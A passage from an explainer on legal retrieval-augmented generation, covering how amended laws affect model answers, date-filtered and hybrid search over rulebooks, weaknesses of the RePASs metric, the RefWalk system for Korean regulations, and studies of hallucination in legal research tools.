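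The audit overstates how often the right answer has changed, because it counts a decision even if only one cited section was reworded. It is also weak evidence about regulators' own rules, which may change more or less often than statutes. But even among decisions from the 2010s, half had a cited section rewritten within five years.

### What the wrong version costs

To measure the effect on answers, the Thai team gave 13 open-weight models the sections the court had relied on, once in the version in force on the decision date and once in the current version. The marks are again out of 10.

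| What happened to the cited law | Questions | Points lost with the current text |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 487 | 0.01 |
| Amended, wording only | 331 | 0.00 |
| Amended, rule changed | 428 | 0.45 |
| All amended | 759 | 0.25 |
| Repealed | 424 | 0.79 |

Lawmakers can rewrite a sentence without changing the rule. A section of the Civil and Commercial Code used to divide marital property equally between "the man and the woman", and now divides it between the spouses. A model reading either version will correctly give each spouse half. A small edit can also change a rule, as when an amendment to the Bankruptcy Act replaced "the two preceding sections" with "Section 115" and so removed a protection for some buyers. The size of an edit is thus a poor guide to its importance. (The paper's text describes the sorting into wording and rule changes as manual, while a table caption attributes it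 to a judge.)

The 0.79 for repealed law reflects a loss from missing text rather than misleading text. A repealed section has no current text, so the models had to answer without it.

These average losses are small compared with the 0.8 to 2.4 points gained from having any legal text at all. The strongest of the 13 models lost more than average, 0.45 points on amended law and 1.35 on repealed law, presumably because it made more use of the text. The experiment did not include the leading commercial models.

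#### The sister's claim

One case shows how much can depend on which version of a law applies. A woman with voluntary social insurance died without a spouse, children, living parents or a named beneficiary. Her sister claimed the old-age lump sum from Thailand's Social Security Fund, arguing that the contributions were savings and that she was the legal heir. A labour court agreed, but the Supreme Court reversed the ruling in 2014 because section 77 quater of the Social Security Act listed the relatives who could receive the money and did not include siblings.

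Parliament later added a paragraph to the section. If none of the listed relatives exists, the money now goes first to full siblings, then to half siblings and grandparents. A model that read the old text answered no, as the court had. The same model read the current text and answered yes, with the sister first in line. (The paper gives inconsistent dates for the two versions, but all of them put the change after the decision.)

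Both answers cite section 77 quater, so a program that compares section numbers with the court's would mark both citations as correct. Someone who looks up the section today would find that it supports the wrong answer. Across the questions where the rule had changed, using the current text lowered citation F1 by only 0.04. Agreement with the court's verdict on amended law also fell only slightly, from 59.2% to 57.6%. Most of the lost points were for reasoning, so grading only the verdict would miss most of the loss.

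### Benchmarks that ignore the date

Akarajaradwong and colleagues examined 53 legal benchmarks from 19 jurisdictions. Of these, 44 cite statutes in at least some of their reference answers, but only 10 give a date for every question and 9 identify the version of the law. They conclude that none of the 53 grades a model on which version of the law it uses.

That conclusion seems too strong, because their list includes the Chinese test described above, which gives credit for a provision only if the model also picks the right version, and a German test with a separate mark for applying the right version. But the broader criticism holds, because a benchmark without dates can start penalising correct answers when the law changes, and its users may not notice. The Thai team found that 2.3% of the statute citations in its own previous benchmark were out of date after two years. The European Banking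 Authority's answers, which researchers have used as an answer key, carry the same risk.

### Searching by date

The remedy is to make the date part of the search. A system for Norland's rulebook could work like this:

1. Store each version of each provision with the dates on which it started and stopped applying. Rule 7.3 has one entry that ends on 31 December 2025 and another that starts on 1 January 2026. Repealed rules stay in the collection.
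2. Read the relevant date from the question. If the officer writes that the firm learned of the downgrade on 14 October 2025, the system uses that date.
3. Remove every version that did not apply on that date, and search what is left.
4. Show the version in the answer, for instance "ten business days (Rule 7.3, in force until 31 December 2025)", so that the officer can check it.

Taking the amended text from an official publisher is safer than having a model work it out. According to *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, an earlier study found that models merging an amendment into a statute produced exactly the right text half the time, and 21% of the time when they had to apply a chain of amendments. The system must also distinguish the date a regulator published a change from the date it took effect, as *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) recommends. If no version applied on the date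 in question, the system should report this instead of using the current version.

The second step is often the hardest. The date that matters is usually that of the events, not that of the question, and one case can involve several dates. Suppose a bank loses its rating on 22 December 2025 and the payment firm finds out on 5 January 2026. The deadline runs from the day the firm finds out, which suggests that the five-day version applies, but a transitional provision might require a different one, so the system has to retrieve transitional provisions too. These provisions sometimes make the choice of version less important. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) notes, for instance, that the current German rules on complex surgery still state the minimum number of pancreatic operations that applied in 2022, 2023 and 2024.

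The third step is necessary because a search program that ranks by similarity can hardly distinguish two versions that differ by one number. The order of the steps can vary. Cymbler, Guez and Fabre (2026), in *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG*, first found the relevant articles of the French tax code and then selected the version that applied on the date in question. In either order, a program selects the version by its dates, so the model doesn't have to infer which one applies.

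#### Results in France and Germany

The French system answered 98.3% of 209 questions correctly, averaged over 11 models. The same models scored 3.0% from memory and 2.7% with only the current text. The two low scores are weak evidence of how models do on ordinary tax questions, because the researchers had removed questions that any model could answer from memory and almost all those whose answer was still in the current text. The 98.3% score is more informative, although the task was fairly easy once the model had the right version, because each question asked for a single number and 84% named the article.

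*Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) tested language models on 312 German questions that required more legal reasoning. In one, a tenant objects by email in February 2025 to losing a flat. The objection is valid, but before 1 January 2025 it would have needed a signed letter. For single-provision questions, the table shows the percentage of answers to which an LLM judge gave full marks for the legal outcome. The ranges cover two ways of searching the dated collection.

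| Model | Law that applies | Memory | Web search | Dated retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.1 | Changed after training | 40 | 47 | 83 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Changed after training | 24 | 63 | 83–87 |
| ChatGPT-5.2 | Older version | 50 | 47 | 73 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Older version | 35 | 64 | 79–81 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Older version | 37 | 40 | 44–50 |

Many of the questions have a yes-or-no answer, so ChatGPT-5.1's score of 40% from memory is no better than guessing, and none of those answers got full marks for reasoning. Web search was less reliable than retrieval with a date filter, and it did worse on questions about events before late 2014 than on later ones, probably because search engines favour current pages. When Prior and colleagues removed the date filter for some questions, accuracy dropped substantially, though they don't say by how much.

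The 13 open-weight models in the Thai experiment gained much less from dated search, on average 0.11 points out of 10 on amended law and 0.47 on repealed law. A date filter can't help when the search misses the provision, and the dated search found the court's sections only 48% of the time, compared with 40% when the search covered only current law. Some models also hardly used the search.

### Where to find dated text

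Of the countries in these studies, France makes it easiest to find the version of a law in force on a given date. Its official legal database, Légifrance, lets a program download every version of an article with its start date, end date and status, including versions that take effect as late as 2031. The UK, Australia and Canada also publish statutes as they stood on past dates. The UK's legislation.gov.uk lets readers choose a date for many laws and download the text in a structured format, and it flags amendments that its editors have not yet added.

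Germany has no official machine-readable archive of past versions, according to Prior and colleagues, who had to use a privately run website. (Cymbler and colleagues list the German government's site among those with dated versions, but the German team's experience suggests otherwise.)

The Basel Committee publishes its consolidated standards online as the Basel Framework, which shows when each version of a chapter takes effect. National law can set different dates. The final Basel III capital standards, for example, have a start date of 1 January 2023 in the Framework, but the EU applied most of its version from 1 January 2025. A system that answers questions for a European bank needs the dates from EU law.

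Through a programme called SMART, ISO and the IEC are developing standards that software can read and apply directly. This could make it easier to tell clauses and editions apart, but under ISO's licence customers would still need separate permission to give the text to a model. Dates are also less useful for selecting a technical standard, because a contract can require an older edition and a phone may follow an older 3GPP release. The system then has to filter by the edition or release that applies, even if a newer one was available on the date in question.

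## Finding the governing provision

A date filter can narrow a rulebook to the text in force, but the search program still has to find the governing provision among thousands of others. If it fails, the model has to answer from memory or from the wrong rule.

### From a rulebook to a ranked list

The simplest way to split a document into passages is to cut it every few hundred words, regardless of where sections begin or end. Prior, Milanova and Schultz (2026), in *Chunking German Legal Code*, compared 21 ways of splitting and indexing Germany's civil code, using 525 questions from members of the public. They measured Recall@10, the share of the right passages that appear among the first ten results. A question that needs two sections scores 0.5 if only one makes the top ten. Splitting by section or subsection gave the best average recall, 0.46 to 0.47, and splitting into fixed-length pieces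 was among the worst methods.

Splitting a document in the wrong place can separate a rule from its exception. Under section 112 of the code, minors can make contracts for a business they have permission to run. The next sentence excludes contracts that need a family court's approval. A language model used to split the text put these two sentences in different passages. If a system retrieved only the first passage, its answer would leave out the exception.

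The standard way to score passages by keywords is a formula called BM25. Each word a passage shares with the question adds to its score. Words that are rare in the collection add more, each repetition adds less than the last, and an adjustment for length keeps long passages from scoring higher just because they contain more words. BM25 works well for exact terms such as "Rule 7.3", but it doesn't match synonyms. If a compliance officer asks about a "downgrade", BM25 won't match that word to a rule about a bank that "loses its investment-grade credit rating".

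Embedding search can make that connection. A small language model called an encoder turns each passage into a long list of numbers, its embedding, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The system converts the question the same way and ranks the passages by how closely their embeddings match the question's. Embedding search is weak at distinguishing near-identical clauses because their embeddings are nearly identical too.

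Many systems therefore combine the two scores. Deußer and colleagues, who studied the Abu Dhabi rulebooks, used this formula:

$$s = \alpha\,\frac{s_{\text{embedding}}}{\max s_{\text{embedding}}} + (1-\alpha)\,\frac{s_{\text{BM25}}}{\max s_{\text{BM25}}}$$

The embedding and keyword scores were each divided by the highest score of that kind for the question, so both had a maximum of 1. The embedding score's weight, α, was 0.8, so it counted four times as much as the keyword score.

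Suppose the officer in Norland asks how quickly a firm must report that a bank has lost its investment-grade rating. The governing provision is Rule 7.3. Rule 7.5, say, covers bank mergers, and Rule 4.6 covers a shortfall in client money.

| Passage | Embedding score | BM25 score | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 7.3 | 0.76 | 12 | 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 1.00 = 0.96 |
| Rule 7.5 | 0.80 | 6 | 0.8 × 1.00 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.90 |
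| Rule 4.6 | 0.56 | 3 | 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.61 |

The embedding search alone would rank Rule 7.5 first, since both rules are about notifying the regulator of changes at a bank. Matching on the words "investment-grade" and "rating" moves Rule 7.3 to the top.

The system then limits how many passages the model sees. Deußer and colleagues kept at most ten, dropped any that scored below 0.7, and cut the list at the first drop of more than 0.2 between consecutive passages. Rule 4.6 fails both score tests. But this filter can't detect when a rulebook doesn't cover the question. The passage with the highest embedding score always gets at least 0.8, however poor the match, because the formula compares passages only with each other.

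### Similar clauses and cross-references

General-purpose search works poorly when the wording of a clause doesn't show where it applies. *StrucChunk* (2026) gives the example of a revenue code in which sections 27 and 89/1 both govern charges for late payment but belong to different chapters. A search that uses only the text of the two sections has little basis for choosing between them. *Towards Reliable Retrieval in RAG Systems for Large Legal Datasets* (2025) describes the same problem with non-disclosure agreements, which are so uniform that a search often returns the right kind of clause from the wrong agreement. Collections that cover several countries probably have a similar problem when regulators borrow each other's wording.

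One remedy is to add the missing information to each passage before indexing it. The system can include the path to each section, such as the title of the law and the chapter, which changes the embedding enough to tell similar sections apart. In Anthropic's method, a language model reads the whole document and writes a short introduction to each passage. *CRAwLeR* (Jalocha and Michelsen, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's own tests, this method combined with BM25 reduced the share of searches that missed the right passage by 49%. However, model-written introductions did worse on the German civil code than indexing whole sections, so the benefit seems to depend on the documents.

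Cross-references are harder to deal with, because the words that match the question may be in a different passage from the answer. In an example from Jalocha and Michelsen, someone asks whose costs are reimbursed if an officer fails to complete training through their own fault. The answer is in a passage that says the costs of the police shall be reimbursed "in the cases referred to in paragraph 4(1)". That passage mentions neither training nor fault. Paragraph 4(1) mentions both, so a search program will tend to rank it higher, even though it doesn't answer the question.

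Jalocha and Michelsen built Danish and Polish tests from such references and removed the questions that an ordinary search could already answer. Even after a language model had added context to every passage, the best systems had a Recall@10 of only 0.55 for Danish and 0.59 for Polish. The passages that explained a reference often outranked the one with the answer. (A manual check suggested that about a fifth of the questions were flawed, for example because they didn't need the reference.)

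Embedding-based retrieval may also face a mathematical limit when a question needs several provisions. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (2025) proves that, for embeddings of any fixed length, some collections contain combinations of documents that no question can bring up together as the top results. The proof doesn't identify these combinations, so it is unclear how often the limit matters for rulebooks.

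### The Abu Dhabi rulebooks

ObliQA, a public test of search over a regulator's rules, covers 40 documents from Abu Dhabi Global Market, a financial centre. Gokhan, Wang and colleagues (*RIRAG*, 2024) built it by having GPT-4 write 27,869 questions from passages in those documents. About three-quarters of the questions need only one passage. Experts from the centre checked 991 questions and judged that 87% of the passages linked to them were relevant.

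BM25, a keyword search method, had a Recall@10 of 0.761 on the original test questions. Three fairly small neural search models scored between 0.743 and 0.777, and the best model, with nearly eight billion parameters, scored 0.795. Keyword search probably does so well because GPT-4 was given the passage when it wrote each question and reused some of the passage's words. A compliance officer who hasn't found the rule yet is less likely to use its wording.

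#### Shared documents

Deußer and colleagues noticed that the training and test questions came from overlapping sets of documents. A search model could therefore be trained on a passage that answers one question and then tested on another question with the same answer passage, which would inflate its score.

They fixed this by pooling all the questions and splitting the documents instead, with 32 for training, six for validation and two for a final test. They discarded 989 questions that needed passages from more than one group. This makes the scores more trustworthy but the test easier in one respect, because every discarded question needed more than one passage. The search still covered all 13,705 passages from the 40 documents.

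#### A retriever in three stages

The study started from LegalBERT, an encoder trained on legal text, and improved it in stages. These are the results on the validation questions, with two other search methods for comparison:

| Search method | Recall@10 |
|---|---|
| LegalBERT without further training | 0.256 |
| After entailment tuning | 0.495 |
| After contrastive tuning | 0.732 |
| Combined with BM25 | 0.774 |
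| BM25 alone | 0.678 |
| E5-large-v2, a general-purpose encoder | 0.758 |

LegalBERT learned legal vocabulary by filling in missing words in legal documents. That training doesn't teach it to give a question and its answer similar embeddings, so it starts out as a poor search tool.

Entailment tuning trains the encoder to connect a passage with the claims it supports. A program rewrites each training question as a statement, so a "who" question becomes a statement about the responsible party. The encoder receives the right passage followed by this statement, with about 80% of the statement's words hidden. It has to restore the hidden words, and too few remain for it to do this without using the passage.

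Contrastive tuning then adjusts the embeddings directly. The encoder receives 16 questions at a time with their passages, and training moves each question closer to its own passage and away from the other 15. Developers often add wrong passages that look right to make the task harder. When Deußer and colleagues tried this, recall fell. In a rulebook, a passage that resembles the right one is often another valid answer, so training was moving questions away from passages the encoder should have found.

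Adding BM25 raised recall by only 0.042, but it raised the mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1 divided by the position of the right passage, from 0.518 to 0.594. Much of the benefit thus came from moving up passages that the encoder had already found.

The gain from 0.256 to 0.774 shows that training on a regulator's documents can turn a poor search tool into a good one. It is weaker evidence that a firm needs such training. E5-large, which had no training on these rulebooks, scored 0.758, while the trained encoder scored 0.732 without BM25. Deußer and colleagues didn't report results for E5-large combined with BM25, which might well have matched their system. They also used the validation questions to decide how long to train, which may explain part of their system's small lead over E5-large.

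*AUEB-Archimedes at RIRAG-2025* (Chasandras, Chlapanis and Androutsopoulos, 2024) describes an entry in a competition based on ObliQA. Adding BM25 to a general-purpose OpenAI encoder raised recall from 0.739 to 0.789 on the original test questions. The team's best combination, BM25 with two commercial encoders for law and finance, reached 0.811. With a reranking step added, that combination scored only 0.694 on 446 questions that the organisers had kept hidden, so results on the public questions may be too optimistic.

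### A good score without any passages

Better search should produce better answers, but the standard measure for ObliQA can't show whether it does. Gokhan and colleagues designed this measure, called RePASs, to grade an answer against the retrieved passages without needing a model answer. It has three components, which small language models calculate sentence by sentence:

- *Entailment*, E, is how well the passages support the answer. For each sentence in the answer, the program takes the highest probability that any sentence in the passages implies it, then averages these probabilities.
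- *Contradiction*, C, is the same calculation for the probability that a passage sentence contradicts the answer.
- *Obligation coverage*, O, is the share of the obligations in the passages that at least one sentence of the answer implies with a probability above 0.7.

The formula combines them into a score between 0 and 1:

$$\text{RePASs} = \frac{E - C + O + 1}{3}$$

The closed-book test of two compact models, described earlier, was a control for this measure. Deußer and colleagues graded the closed-book answers against the passages that the models would have received. These are the scores for one of the models, Qwen2.5:

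| Qwen2.5 | E | C | O | RePASs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without passages | 0.883 | 0.081 | 0.169 | 0.657 |
| With passages | 0.894 | 0.189 | 0.301 | 0.668 |

Answers written with and without passages scored almost the same, even though those without passages misstated obligations and cited nothing. The gap was 0.011 for both Teuken and the other model.

With passages, the model covered more obligations, which added 0.132 before the division by three, but contradiction rose by 0.108 and cancelled most of the gain. An answer that gives a particular deadline or threshold is much more likely than a vague one to conflict with some sentence in the passages. Vague sentences also score well on entailment, because the program uses the single best match, and a statement such as "firms must maintain adequate records" has support somewhere in most rulebooks.

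A more basic fault is that the formula doesn't include the question. Suppose an answer is one sentence copied from a retrieved passage and unrelated to what the user asked. Entailment would be close to 1, and contradiction and coverage could both be close to 0. The score would then be about (1 − 0 + 0 + 1)/3, or 0.667, practically the same as Qwen's score with retrieval.

Chasandras and colleagues exploited this in the competition. Their program took the sentences that state obligations from the retrieved passages and joined them together, without trying to answer the question. It scored 0.947, well above answers written by human experts. When GPT-4o-mini used the same obligations to answer the questions, the score fell to 0.562. The contradiction score seems particularly unreliable. In the tests by Gokhan and colleagues, the experts' answers scored 0.334 on it, about four times the score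 of Qwen's answers from memory, although the questions were different.

The control is therefore evidence against the measure, not against retrieval. Deußer and colleagues measured the improvement in search directly, but they didn't count how many answers were wrong with and without passages, so the benefit to the user remains unknown. The same doubt applies to their other remedy, training the model on 150 to 200 examples of answering from retrieved passages. This raised Qwen's RePASs from 0.668 to 0.725 on the Abu Dhabi questions, but on Australian case law the trained model scored lower than the original.

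### Following references through Korean rules

Few ObliQA questions require a system to follow references from one document to another. *Citation-Closure Retrieval and Per-Rule Attribution for Real-World Regulatory Compliance Question Answering* (Ju and Lee, 2026) introduces a test for this, RegOps-Bench, built from 12 Korean documents with 718 articles. Most of the documents govern public research funding. They form five tiers: statutes, decrees, ministerial rules, administrative notices and a manual for practitioners. Each lower tier fills in details that a higher one leaves open.

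One of the questions is about the limit on performance bonuses that an institution pays out of its indirect costs. If the institution is a university, a search for "university" will find Article 51 of the spending standards, which contains no percentage and only extends Article 43, on government-funded institutes, to universities. Article 43 sets the limit at 10% of the institution's total indirect costs for the year. For companies, Article 69 sets it at 10% of the individual project's indirect costs. A system that finds Article 69 but not Article 43 would give a university the correct percentage but apply it to the project's indirect costs instead of the institution's total for the year.

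The test has 231 questions. Of these, 56 come from an official list of frequently asked questions, and Gemini 3 Flash wrote the rest by varying those 56. Ju and Lee sorted the questions into four levels of difficulty. Answering the easiest takes 1.3 articles on average, and answering the hardest takes 6.1, often from different documents.

#### How RefWalk searches

Ju and Lee also built a search system called RefWalk. Before anyone asks a question, a program maps the links between articles by looking for the standard phrases that Korean drafters use. "As prescribed by the Presidential Decree", for example, produces a delegation link from the statute to the decree. RefWalk then handles each question as follows:

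1. A language model extracts the topic and the conditions, such as the type of institution, the amount and the timing.
2. The system prepares three queries: the original question, the topic with its conditions, and all of these together.
3. An embedding search with the combined query finds candidate articles. The system adds articles one link away, following citations and delegations, and multiplies their scores by 0.7 because they are indirect evidence.
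4. A second model, called a reranker, reads each candidate alongside each query and produces three rankings.
5. The system merges the rankings and keeps the top ten articles.

To merge the rankings, RefWalk gives each article *d* a score based on its best position:

$$\text{score}(d) = \max_{v} \frac{1}{60 + \text{rank}_v(d)}$$

Here *v* stands for one of the three queries. The more common method adds the three fractions. Suppose one article ranks first for one query and 40th for the other two, while another ranks tenth for all three. Adding gives the first article 1/61 + 1/100 + 1/100, or about 0.036, and the second 3/70, or about 0.043, so the second wins. RefWalk's formula uses only each article's largest fraction, so the first wins by 1/61 to 1/70. This formula helps when only one version of the question reveals that an article is relevant. It raised recall from 0.362 to 0.440 on questions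 at the third level of difficulty, but there were only 45 of them. Adding did slightly better on the other levels.

The 60 in the formula hardly matters for most articles, because sorting by the highest fraction is the same as sorting by the best rank. It matters for the manual, whose passages' final scores are multiplied by 0.7 because the manual has less authority. A manual passage ranked first therefore scores less than a statute ranked 27th, and will rarely reach the top ten. A firm that relies on its regulator's guidance would need a milder penalty.

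#### What the search found

The table compares RefWalk with simpler systems and with LightRAG, which links passages that mention the same people or things. The last column is for questions about HIPAA, the US rules on the privacy of health information.

| Search method | Korean rules: Recall@10 | Korean rules: all needed articles in top ten (%) | HIPAA: Recall@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.348 | 25.5 | 0.94 |
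| LightRAG | 0.453 | 32.5 | 1.00 |
| Embedding search | 0.559 | 38.5 | 0.90 |
| Embedding search and reranker | 0.579 | 39.0 | 0.94 |
| The same, with links between articles | 0.606 | 43.3 | 0.94 |
| RefWalk | 0.638 | 45.9 | 0.99 |

Following legal references raised the score by only about 0.03. RefWalk still missed at least one necessary article for more than half the questions, and at the hardest level it found the complete set for only six of 57. LightRAG, which follows links between entities instead of legal references, did worse than a plain embedding search.

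BM25 did much worse here than on ObliQA. The Korean questions describe a practitioner's situation, so they may share fewer words with the rules. Korean also attaches endings to words, which can prevent exact matches unless the search program removes the endings.

The systems performed similarly on the HIPAA questions because one rule is usually enough to answer each of them. Ju and Lee wrote the 100 questions using a procedure from *De Jure* (Guliani, Gill and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to extract individual rules from regulations. Even BM25, a keyword-search method, found the right rule 94% of the time. A vendor that tests its product on questions like these could report nearly perfect search even if the product fails on rules that refer to other rules.

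The low scores on the Korean rules probably make the task look somewhat harder than it is. Ju and Lee's answer key adds some articles automatically, such as the article on prior approval whenever a question involves an exception. Four practitioners reviewed 60 questions, and on a fifth of the questions at least two of them thought the key included unnecessary articles. The reviewers never agreed that an article was missing. The key is also based on some of the same links that RefWalk uses, which may give RefWalk an advantage over systems that don't use them.

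#### Tying each claim to a rule

RefWalk also changes how the model writes its answer. Instead of writing freely and listing its sources at the end, the model has to fill in a form. Each entry starts with the identifier of a retrieved article, followed by the claims that the model takes from it, and the answer comes last. The table shows the effect on citations with Qwen3.6, a model with 35 billion parameters:

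| Search and format | Citation precision | Citation recall | Citation F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding search and reranker, free text | 0.523 | 0.506 | 0.467 |
| RefWalk search, free text | 0.570 | 0.563 | 0.518 |
| RefWalk search, claims tied to articles | 0.680 | 0.536 | 0.549 |

(F1 can be lower than both precision and recall here, presumably because Ju and Lee calculated it for each question and then averaged.)

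Tying claims to articles made the model's citations more accurate but also made it omit more of the correct ones. Ju and Lee accept this trade-off because they consider a false citation more dangerous than a missing one. That isn't always true in compliance, where an omitted article may contain the exception that decides the case.

The larger Gemini 3.1 Pro showed a similar pattern when the full RefWalk system replaced ordinary retrieval. Its citation precision rose from 0.526 to 0.657, though about a third of its citations were still wrong by the answer key. Its answers matched the claims in the reference answers no better than before, with an F1 of 0.417 in both cases.

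These scores also give credit for the right article even if the model cites the wrong paragraph. When the exact paragraph had to match, Qwen's citation F1 with RefWalk fell from 0.549 to 0.381. A compliance officer who follows a citation to the wrong paragraph may have to read the whole article to find the relevant sentence.

On the HIPAA questions, citation F1 did differ between the systems. It was 0.737 for ordinary retrieval and 0.853 for RefWalk with Qwen. Part of this gap may come from the prompts, because only RefWalk's included an instruction to cite one rule by default, which suits questions that usually have one right rule.

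Ju and Lee also gave Qwen exactly the right Korean articles, without any search. Citation F1 rose to 0.829 with free text and 0.760 with the form, so the form was a disadvantage when there were no wrong articles to cite. But the best F1 for the claims themselves was only 0.449, compared with 0.411 after RefWalk's search. The LLM judge may have graded too strictly, but on this evidence, finding the right articles improved the citations much more than it improved what the model said about them.

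## Whether answers match the sources they cite

The model can get the answer wrong even when the search finds the rule that applies. Suppose the compliance officer in Norland asks about a downgraded bank, and the system retrieves Rule 7.3, which sets a five-day deadline for notifying the regulator. The model might add that the firm must move its client money to another bank, which the rule does not say. It might leave out the 20% condition. It might give the right deadline but cite Rule 7.5, on bank mergers, because the search returned that rule too. Or the officer might reply, "I thought it was ten days", and the model might abandon a correct answer.

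In all four cases the citation leads to a real rule on a related subject, so checking that the rule exists would catch nothing.

### Misreading the right text

*LexAgentHallu* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) identifies 27 types of error in systems that use search tools to answer questions about Chinese law. One is quoting out of context. A model can quote the rule that a loan contract is formed when the lender provides the loan, but leave out the words that limit it to loans between natural persons. Another is citing a real article of law for something it doesn't govern, such as the article on a couple's joint property for their joint debts. A third is misreading a search result, such as taking a 2018 case to be from 2008.

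A correct answer can still come with such errors. Zhou and colleagues had an LLM judge examine each step the systems took, as well as the final answer. On questions with a fixed answer, an average of 68% of the correct answers came with at least one error about the law. The figure is probably much lower in everyday use, because the team kept only fixed-answer questions that six other models had got wrong on every attempt. Human experts disagreed with the judge on about 13% of the decisions they checked, so some of the flagged errors may not be real.

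### Commercial legal research tools in 2024

Companies that sell legal research tools once promised that retrieval would prevent hallucinations. In 2023 LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" legal citations, and a Thomson Reuters executive claimed that the company's Westlaw tool avoided hallucinations by relying on trusted content.

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested these claims with 202 questions about American law. They registered the questions publicly before testing, so they couldn't choose questions to suit the result. Legal experts on the team graded every answer by hand. Another grader, working independently, agreed with them on 85% of a sample of 48 answers.

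Magesh and colleagues counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement, or if it was correct but cited a source that didn't support it. They counted refusals and correct answers without citations as incomplete. LexisNexis used "hallucination" more narrowly, promising only that linked citations lead to real documents. As Magesh and colleagues point out, a tool that answered every question with a link to *Brown v. Board of Education* would meet that standard.

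The table shows the results in percent. The last two columns give the share of each tool's hallucinated answers that a poor search or a reasoning error contributed to. Both could contribute to the same answer.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Poor search | Error of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65 | 18 | 17 | 47 | 28 |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42 | 25 | 33 | 20 | 61 |
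| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20 | 62 | about 17 | 34 | 49 |

Practical Law had about the same hallucination rate as Lexis+ mainly because it gave so many incomplete answers. Among complete answers, about 21% from Lexis+ were hallucinated, compared with 44% from Westlaw and nearly half from Practical Law.

Westlaw often found relevant documents but misrepresented them in its answers. According to one answer, a court had recognised players' intellectual property in what they created in the game Second Life, but the cited passage only describes an announcement by the defendant, the company behind the game. Practical Law made a different kind of error. Its answer described the federal evidence rule on statements by dying people as applying, in theory, to any kind of case, when it covers only homicide prosecutions and civil cases.

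The tools still made things up. Westlaw attributed a paragraph to Rule 4007 of the federal bankruptcy rules, but the rules contain no such paragraph. Magesh and colleagues think Westlaw based it on a 1996 court decision that its search had returned.

GPT-4 hallucinated on 43% of the questions when answering from memory, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). The legal research tools therefore did better than a general model without search, but much worse than their advertising suggested. The journal version, *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), reports the same rates for the tools. These figures are now mainly of historical interest because LexisNexis released a second generation of its tool soon after the test. They also don't estimate error rates in everyday use, because Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose difficult questions, including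 some on which American courts disagree.

### Eight systems on data protection and civil law

Users of commercial tools can't see how they work. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) examines eight systems with known components, each pairing one of two search methods (BM25 or an E5 encoder) with one of four models. It uses 149 English questions about the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and 168 French questions about Luxembourg's civil code.

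A program generated the questions and reference answers from the two laws, and a legal expert reviewed them. *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law* (2026), the team's earlier paper on this dataset, reports that the expert also checked 968 claims from a subset of the question-answer pairs and judged 86.6% of them correct. This suggests the reference material contains some errors.

A program graded each answer by splitting it into claims, the smallest statements that can be checked separately, and comparing each claim with the reference evidence. Das and colleagues count a claim as hallucinated if the evidence contradicts it or doesn't support it. They repeated the test without the Mixtral systems on 142 questions written by another legal expert, half on each law. The table shows the percentage of answers with at least one hallucinated claim.

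| Model and search method | GDPR | Civil code | GDPR, expert's questions | Civil code, expert's questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, BM25 | 20.1 | 8.3 | 22.5 | 33.8 |
| GPT-5, E5 | 36.2 | 22.0 | 18.3 | 25.4 |
| GPT-4, BM25 | 30.9 | 15.5 | 18.3 | 9.9 |
| GPT-4, E5 | 20.1 | 9.5 | 4.2 | 8.5 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, BM25 | 20.1 | 41.1 | – | – |
| Mixtral 8x7B, E5 | 21.5 | 13.7 | – | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B, BM25 | 29.5 | 45.8 | 42.3 | 40.8 |
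| Llama 3.1 8B, E5 | 48.3 | 32.1 | 25.4 | 33.8 |

Across all eight systems, about 61% of the answers with a hallucination on the original questions had only one hallucinated claim. Longer answers give a model more chances to make an error. On the GDPR, GPT-5 with BM25 made about 18 claims per answer and hallucinated 1.5% of them, while Mixtral with E5 made six and hallucinated 4.7%. GPT-5's claims were hallucinated about a third as often, but a user would find an error in roughly one answer in five from either system.

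The expert's questions only partly confirm the main pattern of GPT models doing best and Llama worst, though Das and colleagues conclude that they confirm it. GPT-5 with BM25 had the lowest error rate on the original civil code questions, at 8.3%, but reached 33.8% on the expert's questions, the same as Llama with E5. GPT-4 did much better than GPT-5 on the expert's questions. One possible reason for GPT-5's higher error rate is that it wrote longer answers and added background that was true but absent from the reference evidence.

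A stricter count, which includes only claims that the evidence contradicts, puts GPT-5 slightly ahead of GPT-4 on most of the expert's questions, but it doesn't settle the question. The strict rate can't logically be higher than the ordinary one, yet on the original questions it is higher in five of the 16 results. For GPT-5 with BM25 on the civil code, it is 16.6%, twice the ordinary rate. The two counts must come from different checks, so even the best result in the study is uncertain.

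Questions with a false premise were particularly difficult. For example, the systems were asked how the GDPR requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry, which it does not require. The original set had only 13 such questions, but the expert wrote many more. On the expert's questions about the GDPR, all six systems hallucinated more often when the premise was false than on general research questions. Four of the six also did so on the questions about the civil code. The commercial tools in 2024 were most accurate on false premises, but the graders also gave them credit for declining to answer if they mentioned finding no relevant sources.

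#### Can the two studies be compared?

Comparing GPT-5's best results, 8% and 20%, with the 17–33% from 2024 does not show that retrieval has improved. Magesh's graders asked whether an answer was right under current law, so a faithful summary of an overruled case counted as an error. Das's program compared claims with evidence from a single law, with no overruled judgments or other jurisdictions to confuse the model. Most of Das's questions also came from the text of the law, while many of Magesh's concerned disputed points.

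Neither study is good at detecting omissions. Magesh and colleagues counted an incomplete answer as correct if everything in it was true, and the program used in the other study checks only the claims an answer contains. An answer that leaves out an exception could therefore pass in both studies, unless the omission makes another statement false.

### Assistants for the EU AI Act

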